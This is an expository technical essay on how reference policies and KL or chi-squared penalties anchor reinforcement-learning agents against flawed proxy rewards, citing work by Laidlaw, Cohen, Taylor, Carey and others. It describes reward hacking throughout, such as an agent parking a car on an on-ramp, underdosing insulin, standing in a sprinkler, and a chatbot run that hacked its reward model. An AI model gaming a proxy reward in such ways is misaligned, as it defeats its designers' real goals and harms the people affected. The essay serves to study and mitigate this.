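# What makes a reference policy trustworthy enough to anchor a reinforcement-learning agent

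## How a reference policy anchors a reinforcement-learning agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by letting it act and scoring the results. At each step the agent is in some situation, called a state, and picks an action. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The score is called the reward, and training shifts the policy toward actions that bring more of it. Designers often also choose a second policy, the reference policy (also called the base policy, the prior or the anchor), and penalise the agent for behaving differently from it. They do this because rewards contain mistakes. If the reward favours something harmful, having to stay near a well-behaved reference should keep the agent from doing much of it. How much this helps depends on which policy the designers chose and what they know about it.

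### A car on the on-ramp

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, study a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share a highway and its on-ramp with many human drivers. The designers want short commutes, so the true reward, which measures the outcome they care about, is the negative of the total commute time. The agent trains on the average speed of all the cars, which is a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the true one. This proxy seems sensible because higher speeds go with shorter commutes in ordinary traffic.

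The agent permanently parked a self-driving car on the on-ramp. Highway traffic no longer had to make room for merging cars, so the average speed went up, but the drivers behind the parked car waited indefinitely.

This is reward hacking, in which the agent raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls below what the reference policy achieves. The reference sets the threshold because a designer whose agent does worse would have been better off running the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues also use the reference to define a reasonable proxy, which must correlate with the true reward over the reference's occupancy measure, the distribution of states and actions a policy visits over time. Without some such condition, training an agent on the exact opposite of the true reward would count as reward hacking, even though that reward was never a proxy for anything. Average speed meets the condition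 because human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so cases where higher speed doesn't mean a shorter commute have little effect on the correlation.

The effect is large. With a model of human driving as the reference, the true reward (in thousands) was −2.28 for the reference itself and −57.38 for an agent trained on average speed alone. Adding a KL penalty toward the reference, explained below, raised the agent's reward to −1.33, better than the reference. An agent trained directly on commute time reached −0.93. The −1.33 somewhat overstates the method's performance because it is the best result from several penalty strengths, and choosing the best one requires knowing the true reward.

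### The objective and its solution

The standard way to write down "raise the reward but stay close" is the KL-regularized objective. The designers look for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a situation (for a chatbot, a user's prompt) drawn from some distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is an action (the chatbot's response), $r$ is the proxy reward, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The positive number $\beta$ sets how much reward the agent loses for each unit of distance from the reference.

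The distance is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler),

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

the average log-ratio of the agent's probabilities to the reference's. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The average runs over the agent's own actions, and the direction matters. If the agent often does something that the reference almost never does, the log-ratio is large and so is the bill. If the reference never does it at all, the bill is infinite. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, give this as the safety case for KL over other distances. They prove that a cap on total variation distance, which adds up plain differences in probability, lets only the reward-maximizing actions become more likely. When the reward is flawed, those are the ones to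 worry about.

The objective has an exact solution, which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, states and proves:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}.$$

The policy $\pi^*$ gives each action its probability under the reference, multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divided by the total $Z(x)$ so that the results add up to one. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), whose $\beta$ is the reciprocal of the one used here, gives a short proof that this policy is optimal. The proof rewrites the objective for a single situation as $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the agent. The second is never positive and equals zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy.

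To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose the reference driver merges with probability 0.999 and parks on the ramp with probability 0.001, and parking earns 5 more points of proxy reward than merging. With $\beta=5$, the best policy parks 0.27% of the time. With $\beta=1$ it parks 13% of the time, and with $\beta=0.5$, 96%. Only the difference in reward matters, because dividing by $Z$ cancels any constant added to both rewards. If the reference probability of parking were zero, the best policy would never park, whatever the value of $\beta$, because the formula multiplies the reference probability by a factor that depends on reward.

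*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this result to control theory in the 2000s (Kappen in 2005, Todorov in 2007) and to Ziebart's 2010 work on the special case where the reference policy gives every action the same probability. Researchers who fine-tune language models later largely rediscovered it. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) shows that the same form holds at each step of a multi-step task, with an action's long-run value replacing its immediate reward.

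The formula is best read as a target that real training only approximates and that a given run may not reach. Developers can't list every possible response to a prompt, so they sample responses and adjust the network in small steps. For a language model, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward usually arrives once, at the end of the response, while the penalty accrues at every token (a word or piece of a word), as $\beta$ times the difference between the agent's log-probability and the reference's.

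### A price or a cap

The $\beta$ term penalizes the agent for diverging from the reference but doesn't cap the divergence. The alternative is a KL budget, which caps the agent's total KL divergence over an episode (one complete run of the task). Cohen and colleagues define their budget for the worst case over everything the agent might observe. They interpret it as a limit on how much evidence an onlooker could expect to gather that the agent, and not the reference, was choosing the actions.

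If the rewards are known and fixed, a penalty and a budget are nearly equivalent, since each budget corresponds to some value of $\beta$. But designers set $\beta$ before they know what rewards the agent will find. In the on-ramp example, a car that always parks diverges from the reference policy by $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9 nats. Under a penalty, the car will still always park if the reward gap is large enough. A budget of 3 nats rules that out whatever the reward, although the car could still park slightly more than half the time, which is too often to be reassuring.

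Cohen and colleagues ran into this in practice. Their agent, a language model, played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. They began with a constant penalty per token, as was common in industry. Once the agent found a strategy with high enough reward, the penalty became too small to matter, and when they raised it enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything. So they built a network that could not exceed a given budget, which they set at 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens. One team's trouble with tuning on one task is weak evidence alone, but it is unsurprising given the exponential in the solution, because a fixed $\beta$ that seems to restrain the agent when rewards are small restrains it less when they are large.

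Other limits are possible. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, samples from the best-scoring fraction $q$ of the reference's actions. This makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the reference, so with $q=0.1$ the probability of the parked car rises from one in a thousand to at most one in a hundred. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large probability ratios far more heavily than KL divergence does. They use it to prove a lower bound on true reward.

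### Where the reference comes from

All of these methods take $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ as given. In practice somebody has to supply it, and there are four main candidates.

When a reference policy comes from human demonstrations, its probabilities come from how often the recorded people chose each action, and whoever selected those people vouches for them. The recordings don't cover situations that never came up, so designers usually train a model, the imitator, to predict what the recorded person, the demonstrator, would do next. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent can stay close to an imitator without staying close to the demonstrator.

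A pretrained language model is a network trained to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. Its probabilities reflect everyone who wrote that text. Nobody can vouch for all of those writers, but the developer can offer tests of the finished model instead.

For chatbots, the reference policy is usually a checkpoint, a version of the model saved earlier in training, taken after supervised fine-tuning on curated example answers. Zhao points out that this checkpoint already writes fluently, follows instructions and stays near the responses on which the learned reward is reliable. Its developer vouches for it based on whatever evaluations it passed. Some training recipes also update the reference during training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses reference resets, which replace the reference policy with the current policy.

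A scripted controller is a rule that an engineer wrote. Its probabilities follow from the code, and the engineer and anyone who has tested it vouch for it. For a simulated insulin pump, Laidlaw and colleagues started from a PID controller, a standard feedback formula that responds to how far blood sugar is from its target, how long it has been off and how fast it is changing. They then trained an imitator on the controller's output and used the imitator as the reference, so even here the probabilities came from a learned model.

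### What "trustworthy" can mean

The word covers several different properties, and a policy can have one without the others.

Cohen and colleagues call a policy trusted if it avoids the particular bad outcomes one fears, and they claim nothing more for it. If the feared outcome is a blocked on-ramp, a timid driver who merges badly and annoys everyone is still trusted, provided the driver doesn't block the ramp. The argument for keeping an agent close to a reference policy depends first on this kind of trust, because staying close to a policy that already produces the feared outcome does not steer the agent away from it. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) relies on the same idea. Its safety comes from a KL penalty toward the policy that gathered the training data, so that safety is only as good as that policy's record.

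Since reward hacking means doing worse than the reference, an agent with a poor reference can avoid reward hacking and still be useless. A poor reference can also hold a good agent back. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work through a case with one prompt and two answers, one right and one wrong, where an automatic checker accepts both. If the agent already favours the right answer more strongly than the reference does, a penalty that pulls it back towards the reference makes it worse.

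A reference can also be judged by whether it ever takes the good actions the agent is meant to learn. Its support is the set of actions to which it gives non-zero probability, and its coverage is how much probability it gives to the good ones. For a language model, support rules out almost nothing. Zhao notes that nearly every token has some probability, although the probability of a whole response can still be astronomically small. Coverage determines whether training finds a good response in reasonable time, and it is a condition of several of the guarantees that *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* surveys. Wide coverage can also make a reference less trustworthy in the narrow sense, because a reference that spreads its probability widely enough to include unusual good actions will tend to include unusual bad ones.

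Finally, people may not know how the reference behaves, especially in unusual situations. Measurements of how close the agent stays to the reference are also limited to the conditions tested. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) shows that if the KL divergence between the agent and the reference averages $\kappa$ nats over a set of prompts, their rates of unsafe answers on those prompts can differ by at most $\sqrt{\kappa/2}$, or ten percentage points when $\kappa=0.02$. But the bound holds only in the context where the trainers measured the divergence. In that work, they measured it with the model given a safety instruction, so the bound didn't cover ordinary chat without the instruction.

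These gaps create three threats. First, the exponential factor can turn a harmful action that the reference almost never takes into one the agent takes routinely. Second, the agent can inherit the reference's learned biases, because copying the reference incurs no KL penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) observes that KL-regularized training preserves the base policy while tilting it by the reward. A bias in the reference therefore remains unless the reward happens to counteract it. Third, the reference may have latent capabilities that it seldom or never shows in ordinary sampling. The people who vouched for it may never have seen them, and further training may bring them out.

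## What closeness does for true performance, and how good the reference must be

Even if the reference does nothing disastrous and its makers know it well, an agent that trains on a flawed proxy reward near it could still end up worse than the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a condition that rules this out. The condition compares how much proxy reward the agent gained with how far its behaviour moved from the reference, and it also indicates how a better reference helps.

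### How well the proxy tracks the true reward

The result starts from a number $r$ that measures how well the proxy agrees with the true reward while the reference is acting. (In this section $r$ is this correlation, and $\tilde R$ and $R$ are the proxy and true rewards.) Imagine running the reference for a long time and recording both rewards at every step. Subtract from each reward its average, then divide by its standard deviation, the typical size of its swings around that average. Both rewards are now on the same scale, and $r$ is the average of their product:

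$$r=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\tilde R(s,a)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R(s,a)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},R)}{\sigma_{R}}\right].$$

The average runs over $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the reference's occupancy measure. $J(\pi,R)$ is the average reward per step that a policy $\pi$ earns, with later steps weighted somewhat less. The two $\sigma$'s are the standard deviations. Any proxy with $r>0$ qualifies, and at $r=1$ the two rewards are perfectly correlated.

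The correlation depends on both the proxy and the reference. Average speed might not correlate well enough with true performance if the reference often parked on ramps. By choosing a reference, designers also choose the conditions under which their proxy has to work.

Laidlaw and colleagues show that if a reward learned from human ratings has an average squared error on the reference's behaviour of at most $\epsilon$ times the variance of the true reward, then the correlation $r$ is at least $1-\epsilon$. An error of a tenth of the variance gives a correlation of at least 0.9. If people rated another model's outputs instead of the reference's, a low error on those outputs doesn't establish the correlation that the guarantee needs.

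### The bound on true reward

Theorem 5.1 of their paper states that for any policy $\pi$,

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})}\right),$$

provided that the agent never visits a combination of state and action that the reference never visits.

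The left side is what the designers care about: the agent's improvement over the reference in true reward, in units of the true reward's standard deviation under the reference. They can't observe it. The first term in the brackets is the same improvement in proxy reward, which they can observe. The second term is a deduction for distance. Its main ingredient is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures,

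$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)}-1\right],$$

which is zero when the agent behaves exactly like the reference and grows quickly when the agent spends time where the reference seldom goes. The proviso about unvisited combinations is there because the ratio would otherwise divide by zero.

Suppose, for illustration, that $r=0.9$ and an agent has raised its proxy reward by one standard deviation. If the chi-squared divergence is 4, the bound guarantees that true reward rises by at least 0.14 standard deviations. If the divergence is 9, the bound drops to −0.34, so true reward could fall even though the designers would see the same training curve.

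For the proof, let $\tilde Z$ and $Z$ be the proxy and true rewards after rescaling. The part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't account for is $\tilde Z-rZ$, which has mean zero and variance $1-r^2$ under the reference. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from the reference's behaviour to the agent's changes the average of any such quantity by at most its standard deviation under the reference times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. The average of $\tilde Z-rZ$ can therefore rise by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward, and dividing this excess by $r$ converts it into the true reward's units.

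A decent proxy can still go badly wrong in situations the reference rarely encounters, such as the parked car on the on-ramp, because they contribute little to the variance $1-r^2$. If a situation fills only a thousandth of the reference's time, the unaccounted-for part of the proxy could be as large as 14 standard deviations there, even at $r=0.9$. The divergence term guards against this by penalizing the agent for spending much time in such situations.

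### Why the correlation sets the strength of the penalty

Designers can train directly on the right-hand side of the bound. After rescaling it and dropping everything that doesn't depend on the agent, Laidlaw and colleagues arrive at the objective

$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})},\qquad \lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ plays the same role as $\beta$ in the KL-regularized objective, but here a formula sets its value. The weight is $0.14\,\sigma_{\tilde R}$ for a correlation of 0.99, $0.44\,\sigma_{\tilde R}$ for a correlation of 0.9, and $0.87\,\sigma_{\tilde R}$ for a correlation of 0.5. With a perfect proxy, the penalty is zero.

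The weight never needs to exceed $\sigma_{\tilde R}$, however poor the proxy, and designers can measure $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ by running the reference policy and recording the proxy reward. Measuring $r$ is harder because it depends on the true reward, so designers need a trusted score or careful human ratings for at least a sample of the reference's behaviour. A designer who has no idea of $r$ can use the largest weight, but the agent will then hardly depart from the reference.

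A poorer correlation increases the factor $1/r$ at the front of the bound, but it also increases the deduction, so the largest improvement the bound can guarantee is smaller for worse proxies. The bound can never exceed $\frac{1-\sqrt{1-r^2}}{r}\sqrt{\chi^2}$. At a divergence of 1, the guaranteed improvement is at most 0.63 standard deviations for $r=0.9$ and 0.27 for $r=0.5$.

### What the theorem leaves open

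The right-hand side is zero for the reference policy, because its gain over itself and its distance from itself are both zero. A policy that maximizes the right-hand side must therefore score at least zero, so its true reward is at least as high as the reference's. This rules out reward hacking, but the policy may be no better than the reference.

Sometimes there is an obvious reason the bound can't rise above zero. If the reference already earns the highest possible proxy reward, there is no proxy gain to offset the deduction. If the only way to do better is an action the reference never takes, the theorem excludes it. But for every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues also construct an environment where the bound can't rise above zero even though some policy beats the reference on both the true and proxy rewards, using only actions the reference sometimes takes.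 For every correlation, they also construct an environment where maximizing the bound yields the best possible policy. Designers therefore can't tell from the correlation alone which kind of environment they are in, and the case for expecting improvement in practice rests on experiments.

As with the KL-regularized objective, training may not find the best policy in practice. The theorem also concerns average reward, so it sets no separate limit on how often a rare disaster happens.

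The theorem holds however bad the reference is, but it guarantees the agent's performance only relative to the reference. By a corollary, if the reference's true reward is within $\epsilon$ standard deviations of the best achievable, the agent's is within $\epsilon$ minus the right-hand side of the bound. For example, if the reference is 0.2 standard deviations short of the best, an agent whose bound is zero is also within 0.2 of the best, and one whose bound is 0.14 is within 0.06.

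The corollary nearly restates the theorem, but it shows designers that the reference must itself achieve most of the performance they need to be sure of. Any shortfall is measured in units of $\sigma_R$, the standard deviation of true rewards under the reference, so a shortfall of 0.2 standard deviations can be large in absolute terms if the reference is erratic.

### Similar actions, different outcomes

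The bound uses the distance between the two policies' occupancy measures, whereas the usual KL penalty compares their action probabilities in the states the agent visits. This difference matters in the glucose simulator, where the true reward is a standard measure of the patient's health risk and the proxy puts weight on the cost of insulin. An agent trained on this proxy learns to give slightly less insulin than the reference. The two policies act alike at any one step, so a penalty on actions is small. But the missing insulin adds up, and the patient's typical glucose level ends far outside the healthy range. Comparing the states the two policies reach makes the difference between them obvious.

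Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalizing divergence between action distributions can fail for any f-divergence (a family that includes KL and chi-squared) and any increasing function used to scale it. For each such choice, there is an environment in which a policy improves the penalized objective but earns less true reward than the reference policy.

Their construction has a state A, where the true reward is +1 and the proxy reward is −1, and a state B, where these are reversed. An agent can move from A to B but not back. Two other states, where the rewards agree, make the overall correlation positive. Suppose the reference moves from A to B with probability 1% per step and the agent with probability 2%, and the discount factor is 0.99, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. The KL divergence between the two policies in state A is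 only about 0.004 nats, yet A's share of the discounted time spent in A and B drops from a half to a third.

A designer could raise the penalty weight until the penalty exceeds the gain from extra slipping, but the new weight would fail in an environment that runs more slowly. With slipping rates of 0.1% and 0.2% and a correspondingly longer horizon, the divergence shrinks about tenfold while the shift from A to B stays about the same. So no weight fixed in advance is safe in every environment, though the theorem doesn't rule out that some weight on action differences works well in a particular one.

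For a chatbot that writes one response to one prompt, the two kinds of distance are the same, because the prompt is the only state and the model doesn't influence which prompt arrives. For KL divergence, they are also the same when each token counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens produces any given text, so two models can't reach the same state by different routes. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two distances to differ for language-model agents that hold long conversations or use tools. In those settings, the user or the tool also affects what happens next, so this reasoning no longer holds.

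Their separate preference for chi-squared over KL divergence comes from how each measure treats situations that are rare under the reference. Suppose an agent spends 10% of its time in a situation that takes up a thousandth of the reference's time. The KL divergence is 0.37 nats, and the square root of the chi-squared divergence is 3.1. If the situation takes up only a millionth of the reference's time, a thousand times less, the KL divergence rises only to 1.06 nats, while the square root of the chi-squared divergence rises to 100.

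Occupancy measures cannot be read directly from a policy, so Laidlaw and colleagues run both policies, record what each one visits, and train a discriminator network to tell the two sets of records apart. The discriminator's output estimates the log-ratio of the occupancy measures. The researchers convert this estimate into a deduction from the agent's reward, then update the agent and repeat the process. Designers therefore need a reference they can run in the environment in every round. A fixed set of recordings would not respond to new situations, and running an untested reference in the real world could itself do harm.

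### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested these ideas in the traffic and glucose simulators and three other settings. In a pandemic simulator, the agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy omits the political downsides of some decisions. In a chatbot setting, a small reward model is the proxy and a much larger one serves as the true reward. In a toy grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered.

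The reference policies come from different sources. The traffic reference was trained to imitate a standard model of human driving, the glucose reference a hand-written insulin controller, and the pandemic reference a mix of hand-written and real government strategies. The chatbot's reference is a supervised fine-tuned version of Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model from 2023. For the tomato world, the researchers trained a policy on the true reward, then made it act at random 10% of the time to leave room for improvement.

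The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and scores are comparable only within a row. The chi-squared column uses occupancy measures over states and actions.

| Environment | Reference alone | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
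| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | — |
| Tomato world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every row, agents trained on the proxy without a penalty did much worse than the reference, and adding a penalty removed nearly all of the shortfall. Whether the agent also beat the reference depended on which distance the penalty used. In the glucose simulator, the KL penalty on actions raised the agent's score from −599.0 to −73.4, slightly below the reference. The occupancy penalty raised it to −47.6, 86% of the way from the reference to an agent trained on the true reward.

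The glucose result is also the best evidence that careless tuning alone doesn't explain the trouble with action penalties. The researchers tried 14 weights for the KL penalty on actions, the largest 20,000 times the smallest, and none produced a median above the reference's. With small weights the agent hacked the proxy, and with large ones it learned nothing useful.

The results were weaker in the pandemic environment, where the occupancy penalty closed only 11% of the performance gap between the reference and the agent trained on the true reward. The best variant tested, a KL penalty on the states visited, closed 21%. Good lockdown policies may differ so much from the strategies in the reference's training data that a penalty strong enough to prevent hacking also kept the agent from reaching those policies, though the experiments don't isolate the cause.

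Every penalized score in the table, including the −1.33 for traffic, is the best over several weights. A KL weight of 0.00025 on actions gave that −1.33, while 0.0001 gave −45.72. The occupancy penalty tolerated a wider range of weights in most environments, but in the glucose simulator, at a weight of 0.05, the largest the formula allows, the median was −113.3, well below the reference. The theorem rules this out for a policy that maximizes the objective, but we can't assume without checking that the guarantee holds in a training run. Here, presumably, either the network didn't find the maximizer or the discriminator misjudged the distance.

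The chatbot gains are small. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, preferred the agent's responses to the reference's 52.8% of the time with the chi-squared penalty and 51.5% with the KL penalty (medians over five runs). The gap was much wider between the worst runs, at 52.0% for chi-squared and 11.9% for KL, where one of the five runs had hacked the reward. The large reward model is also an imperfect measure of true performance. The researchers found that enough optimization could hack it too, so they left out training on it.

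The tomato world's reference policy is oddly favourable because it was trained on the true reward, and anyone who can do that doesn't need a proxy. The references in these tests were reasonably competent, so the tests don't show what happens with a worse one.

### A safe reference that is weak

Opposing demands on the penalty make a weak reference hard to use. Consider an environment in which designers know three policies: the reference, an ideal policy that does the task well, and a hacking policy that exploits the proxy. Write $P_0$, $P_1$ and $P_2$ for their proxy rewards, and $D_1$ and $D_2$ for the distances of the ideal and hacking policies from the reference. With a penalty weight $\beta$, the ideal policy outscores both of the others only if

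$$\frac{P_2-P_1}{D_2-D_1}\;<\;\beta\;<\;\frac{P_1-P_0}{D_1},$$

assuming that the hack is farther from the reference than the ideal policy is. Below the lower limit, hacking wins. Above the upper limit, staying put wins.

The lower limit on the weight is not always below the upper one. Suppose, for illustration, that the reference, the ideal policy and the hack earn proxy rewards of 10, 20 and 50, and that the ideal policy is 2 nats from the reference. If the hack is 12 nats from the reference, any weight between 3 and 5 ranks the ideal policy first. If the hack is only 5 nats away, the weight would have to be above 10 and below 5, so no weight works. No weight works either if the hack earns more proxy reward than the ideal policy and is at least as close to the reference. Even a weight that ranks the ideal policy first among these three may not be enough, because a fourth policy, such as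 one that hacks occasionally, could outscore them all.

A reference has to be close to good behaviour as well as far from bad behaviour. A weak reference tends to be too far from good behaviour, so a penalty light enough to let the agent improve may also let it hack the reward. A strong reference can fail the test too, but designers can then use a heavy penalty and lose little performance, because the reference is already nearly as good as the ideal policy.

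*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) studies environments with this tension. In one of its four grid worlds, an agent moves up and down a column and steps on arrows that push a box in the arrow's direction. The goal is to push the box up. A faulty cell at the bottom pays a bonus of 5 points each time something presses it, and to keep collecting the bonus, the agent has to step on down-arrows, which push the box the wrong way. A better strategy, which doesn't exploit the fault, is to alternate between two up-arrows. The researchers first trained a policy in a version of the world without the faulty cell, where it had no chance to learn the hack, so it looks like a natural reference.

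They ran such policies unchanged as a comparison called Frozen. In three simulated-robot tasks, the frozen policy came from data that a random policy had collected, and random movement rarely triggers the bonuses the researchers had planted. The frozen policy performed substantially worse than an agent trained on the true reward, while ordinary training on the proxy led to hacking. Neither was satisfactory, so a penalty that kept the agent near the frozen policy would have needed a strength between these extremes, if a suitable one existed.

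Opryshko and colleagues use no anchor. Their method first trains an estimate of how much reward any policy will earn, using experiences that contain no hacking. When the agent receives a reward that differs noticeably from the estimate, the method briefly simulates both learning from the new experience and ignoring it, then scores the two resulting policies with the current estimate. If learning from the experience produces the lower-scoring policy, the method discards the experience. Pressing the faulty cell earns a high reward, but a policy that has learned to press it neglects the up-arrows and so scores lower, which is why the agent never learns the habit.

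Across all seven tasks, the final performance was comparable to that of an agent trained on the true reward. However, the designers must now trust a dataset instead of a policy, because the method needs experiences free of hacking. In the grid worlds, supplying them meant building a safe copy of the environment. In the robot tasks, weak data was enough even though a weak policy was not, because the data only has to show what ordinary reward looks like. The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the estimate. If the estimate is off by at most $\epsilon$ for every policy in question, an experience that the method accepts can lower true performance by up to $2\epsilon$.

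Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, argue more directly against poor references. They argue that a strong penalty toward a poor reference limits how good the agent can get, while a weak one lets it exploit the proxy, so in their setting no penalty weight is likely to bring the agent near the best performance. They took four of the five environments above and gave most of them worse references. The traffic and glucose references learned from only a handful of demonstrations, and the tomato reference visits only three of the tomatoes. The remaining tomatoes are in places that this reference seldom or never goes, where an occupancy penalty is largest.

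The paper's own method, which repairs the proxy reward, outperformed an agent trained with an occupancy penalty toward each reference policy, even though the penalty's divergence and weight were chosen using the true reward.

### Why a random reference worked, and for what

That method also uses a reference policy, but to find and correct errors in the proxy. It trains an agent on the current proxy, then asks a judge to choose the better of two recorded episodes, one from the agent and one from the reference. Where the judge's choice contradicts the proxy, the method learns a correction and adds it to the proxy. It favors corrections that lower the reward for what happened in the worse episode, on the assumption that most proxies go wrong by rewarding something too much. Then it trains a new agent on the corrected proxy and repeats the comparison.

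The training objective has no penalty or other term that keeps the agent near the reference, although in three of the four environments the agent starts training from a copy of the reference.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then replaced their references with randomly initialized networks, which had learned nothing about driving or insulin, and performance was largely unchanged. They argue that the reference's own performance hardly matters for this purpose, as long as it covers the states and actions relevant to the agent's mistakes well enough to give the judge something to contrast them with. They conclude that for many tasks an adequate reference is always available, since anyone can initialize a network at random.

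A random driver who happens to merge gives the judge a useful contrast to an agent that parks on the ramp, and the judge's verdict then corrects the reward. The random driver's other habits do no harm because the agent never has to copy them. Under a penalty for departing from the reference, the agent would have to copy those habits too, so this result does not support anchoring.

The simplest random anchor is a reference that gives every action the same probability. These equal probabilities cancel out in the KL-regularized solution, so which actions the agent favours depends only on the proxy. The penalty makes the agent act more randomly but doesn't steer it away from the hack. A randomly initialized network may not be exactly uniform, but the actions it makes more likely have no connection to what its designers want.

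The information that made the repair work came from the judge and the proxy rather than the reference. The judge in these experiments was a simulation that computed its preferences, with some noise, from the true reward. It supplied 361 comparisons per round in the traffic and tomato environments, 1,521 in the glucose simulator and 6,241 in the pandemic simulator. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues started with a random reward function instead of the flawed proxy in the tomato environment, the method failed to get near the best performance. The method can work with a reference that carries no information about the task, as long as the proxy carries some and the judge is reliable.

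One result in their theory does depend on the reference's quality. If the judge makes no errors and some further conditions hold, then once the agent's policy stops changing between rounds, its true reward is at least as high as the reference's. This is the same kind of floor that Theorem 5.1 provides, and it is nearly worthless when the reference is random. In the glucose simulator, it would guarantee only that the agent treats the patient no worse than an untrained network would.

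## Rare actions: how a small probability becomes a likely one

Theorem 5.1 protects the agent's average true reward, but that average can be high even if the agent occasionally does something disastrous. Suppose the reference takes a harmful action with probability $p$, say one in a million, and an agent trained to stay near that reference takes it with probability $x$. How large $x$ can get depends mostly on how the designers measure "near". Under the usual measure, KL divergence, an agent fewer than five nats from the reference can take a one-in-a-million action more than a third of the time.

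### The quantilizer's cap

The tightest of the common limits comes from the quantilizer. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, spells out Taylor's construction. Rank the reference's actions by proxy reward. Work down from the best until the actions collected have a total reference probability of $q$, discard the rest, and scale up the survivors so that their probabilities add to one. Scaling multiplies each survivor's probability by at most $1/q$, so

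$$x\le\frac{p}{q}.$$

With $q=0.01$, the one-in-a-million action happens at most once in ten thousand choices, even if the proxy ranks it above everything else.

The same step covers harm in general. If action $a$ does harm $c(a)\ge 0$, the quantilizer's expected harm satisfies $\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\le\frac1q\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,c(a)$, so it is at most $1/q$ times the reference's. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of a 0.1-quantilizer, whose expected harm is at most ten times the reference's. The designers don't have to know what the harm is, as long as they believe that the reference seldom causes it. Taylor also proved that no other method has a better worst case of this kind. If an agent takes some action 100 times as often as the reference does, all the unforeseen harm might come from that action.

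The guarantee assumes that the proxy errs only by leaving out harms. Carey shows that if the proxy can also miss benefits of any size, but the harms it misses have a known limit, the best guarantee comes from either plain optimization or plain imitation of the reference. If the proxy can miss both harms and benefits of any size, only imitation has any guarantee.

Carey also trained quantilizers on three simulated tasks by having a network copy the best-scoring fraction of recorded human runs. In one task, a hopping robot earned proxy reward for leaning forward, although the designers wanted it to stay up and travel. On all three tasks, the quantilizers earned more true reward than reinforcement-learning agents trained on the proxy, which gamed it. Compared with a network that copied all the runs, the quantilizer with $q=0.01$ did clearly better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat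 worse on the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task covered by the theoretical guarantee. The bound $p/q$ holds for an exact quantilizer, which a network trained on a few hundred recordings only approximates.

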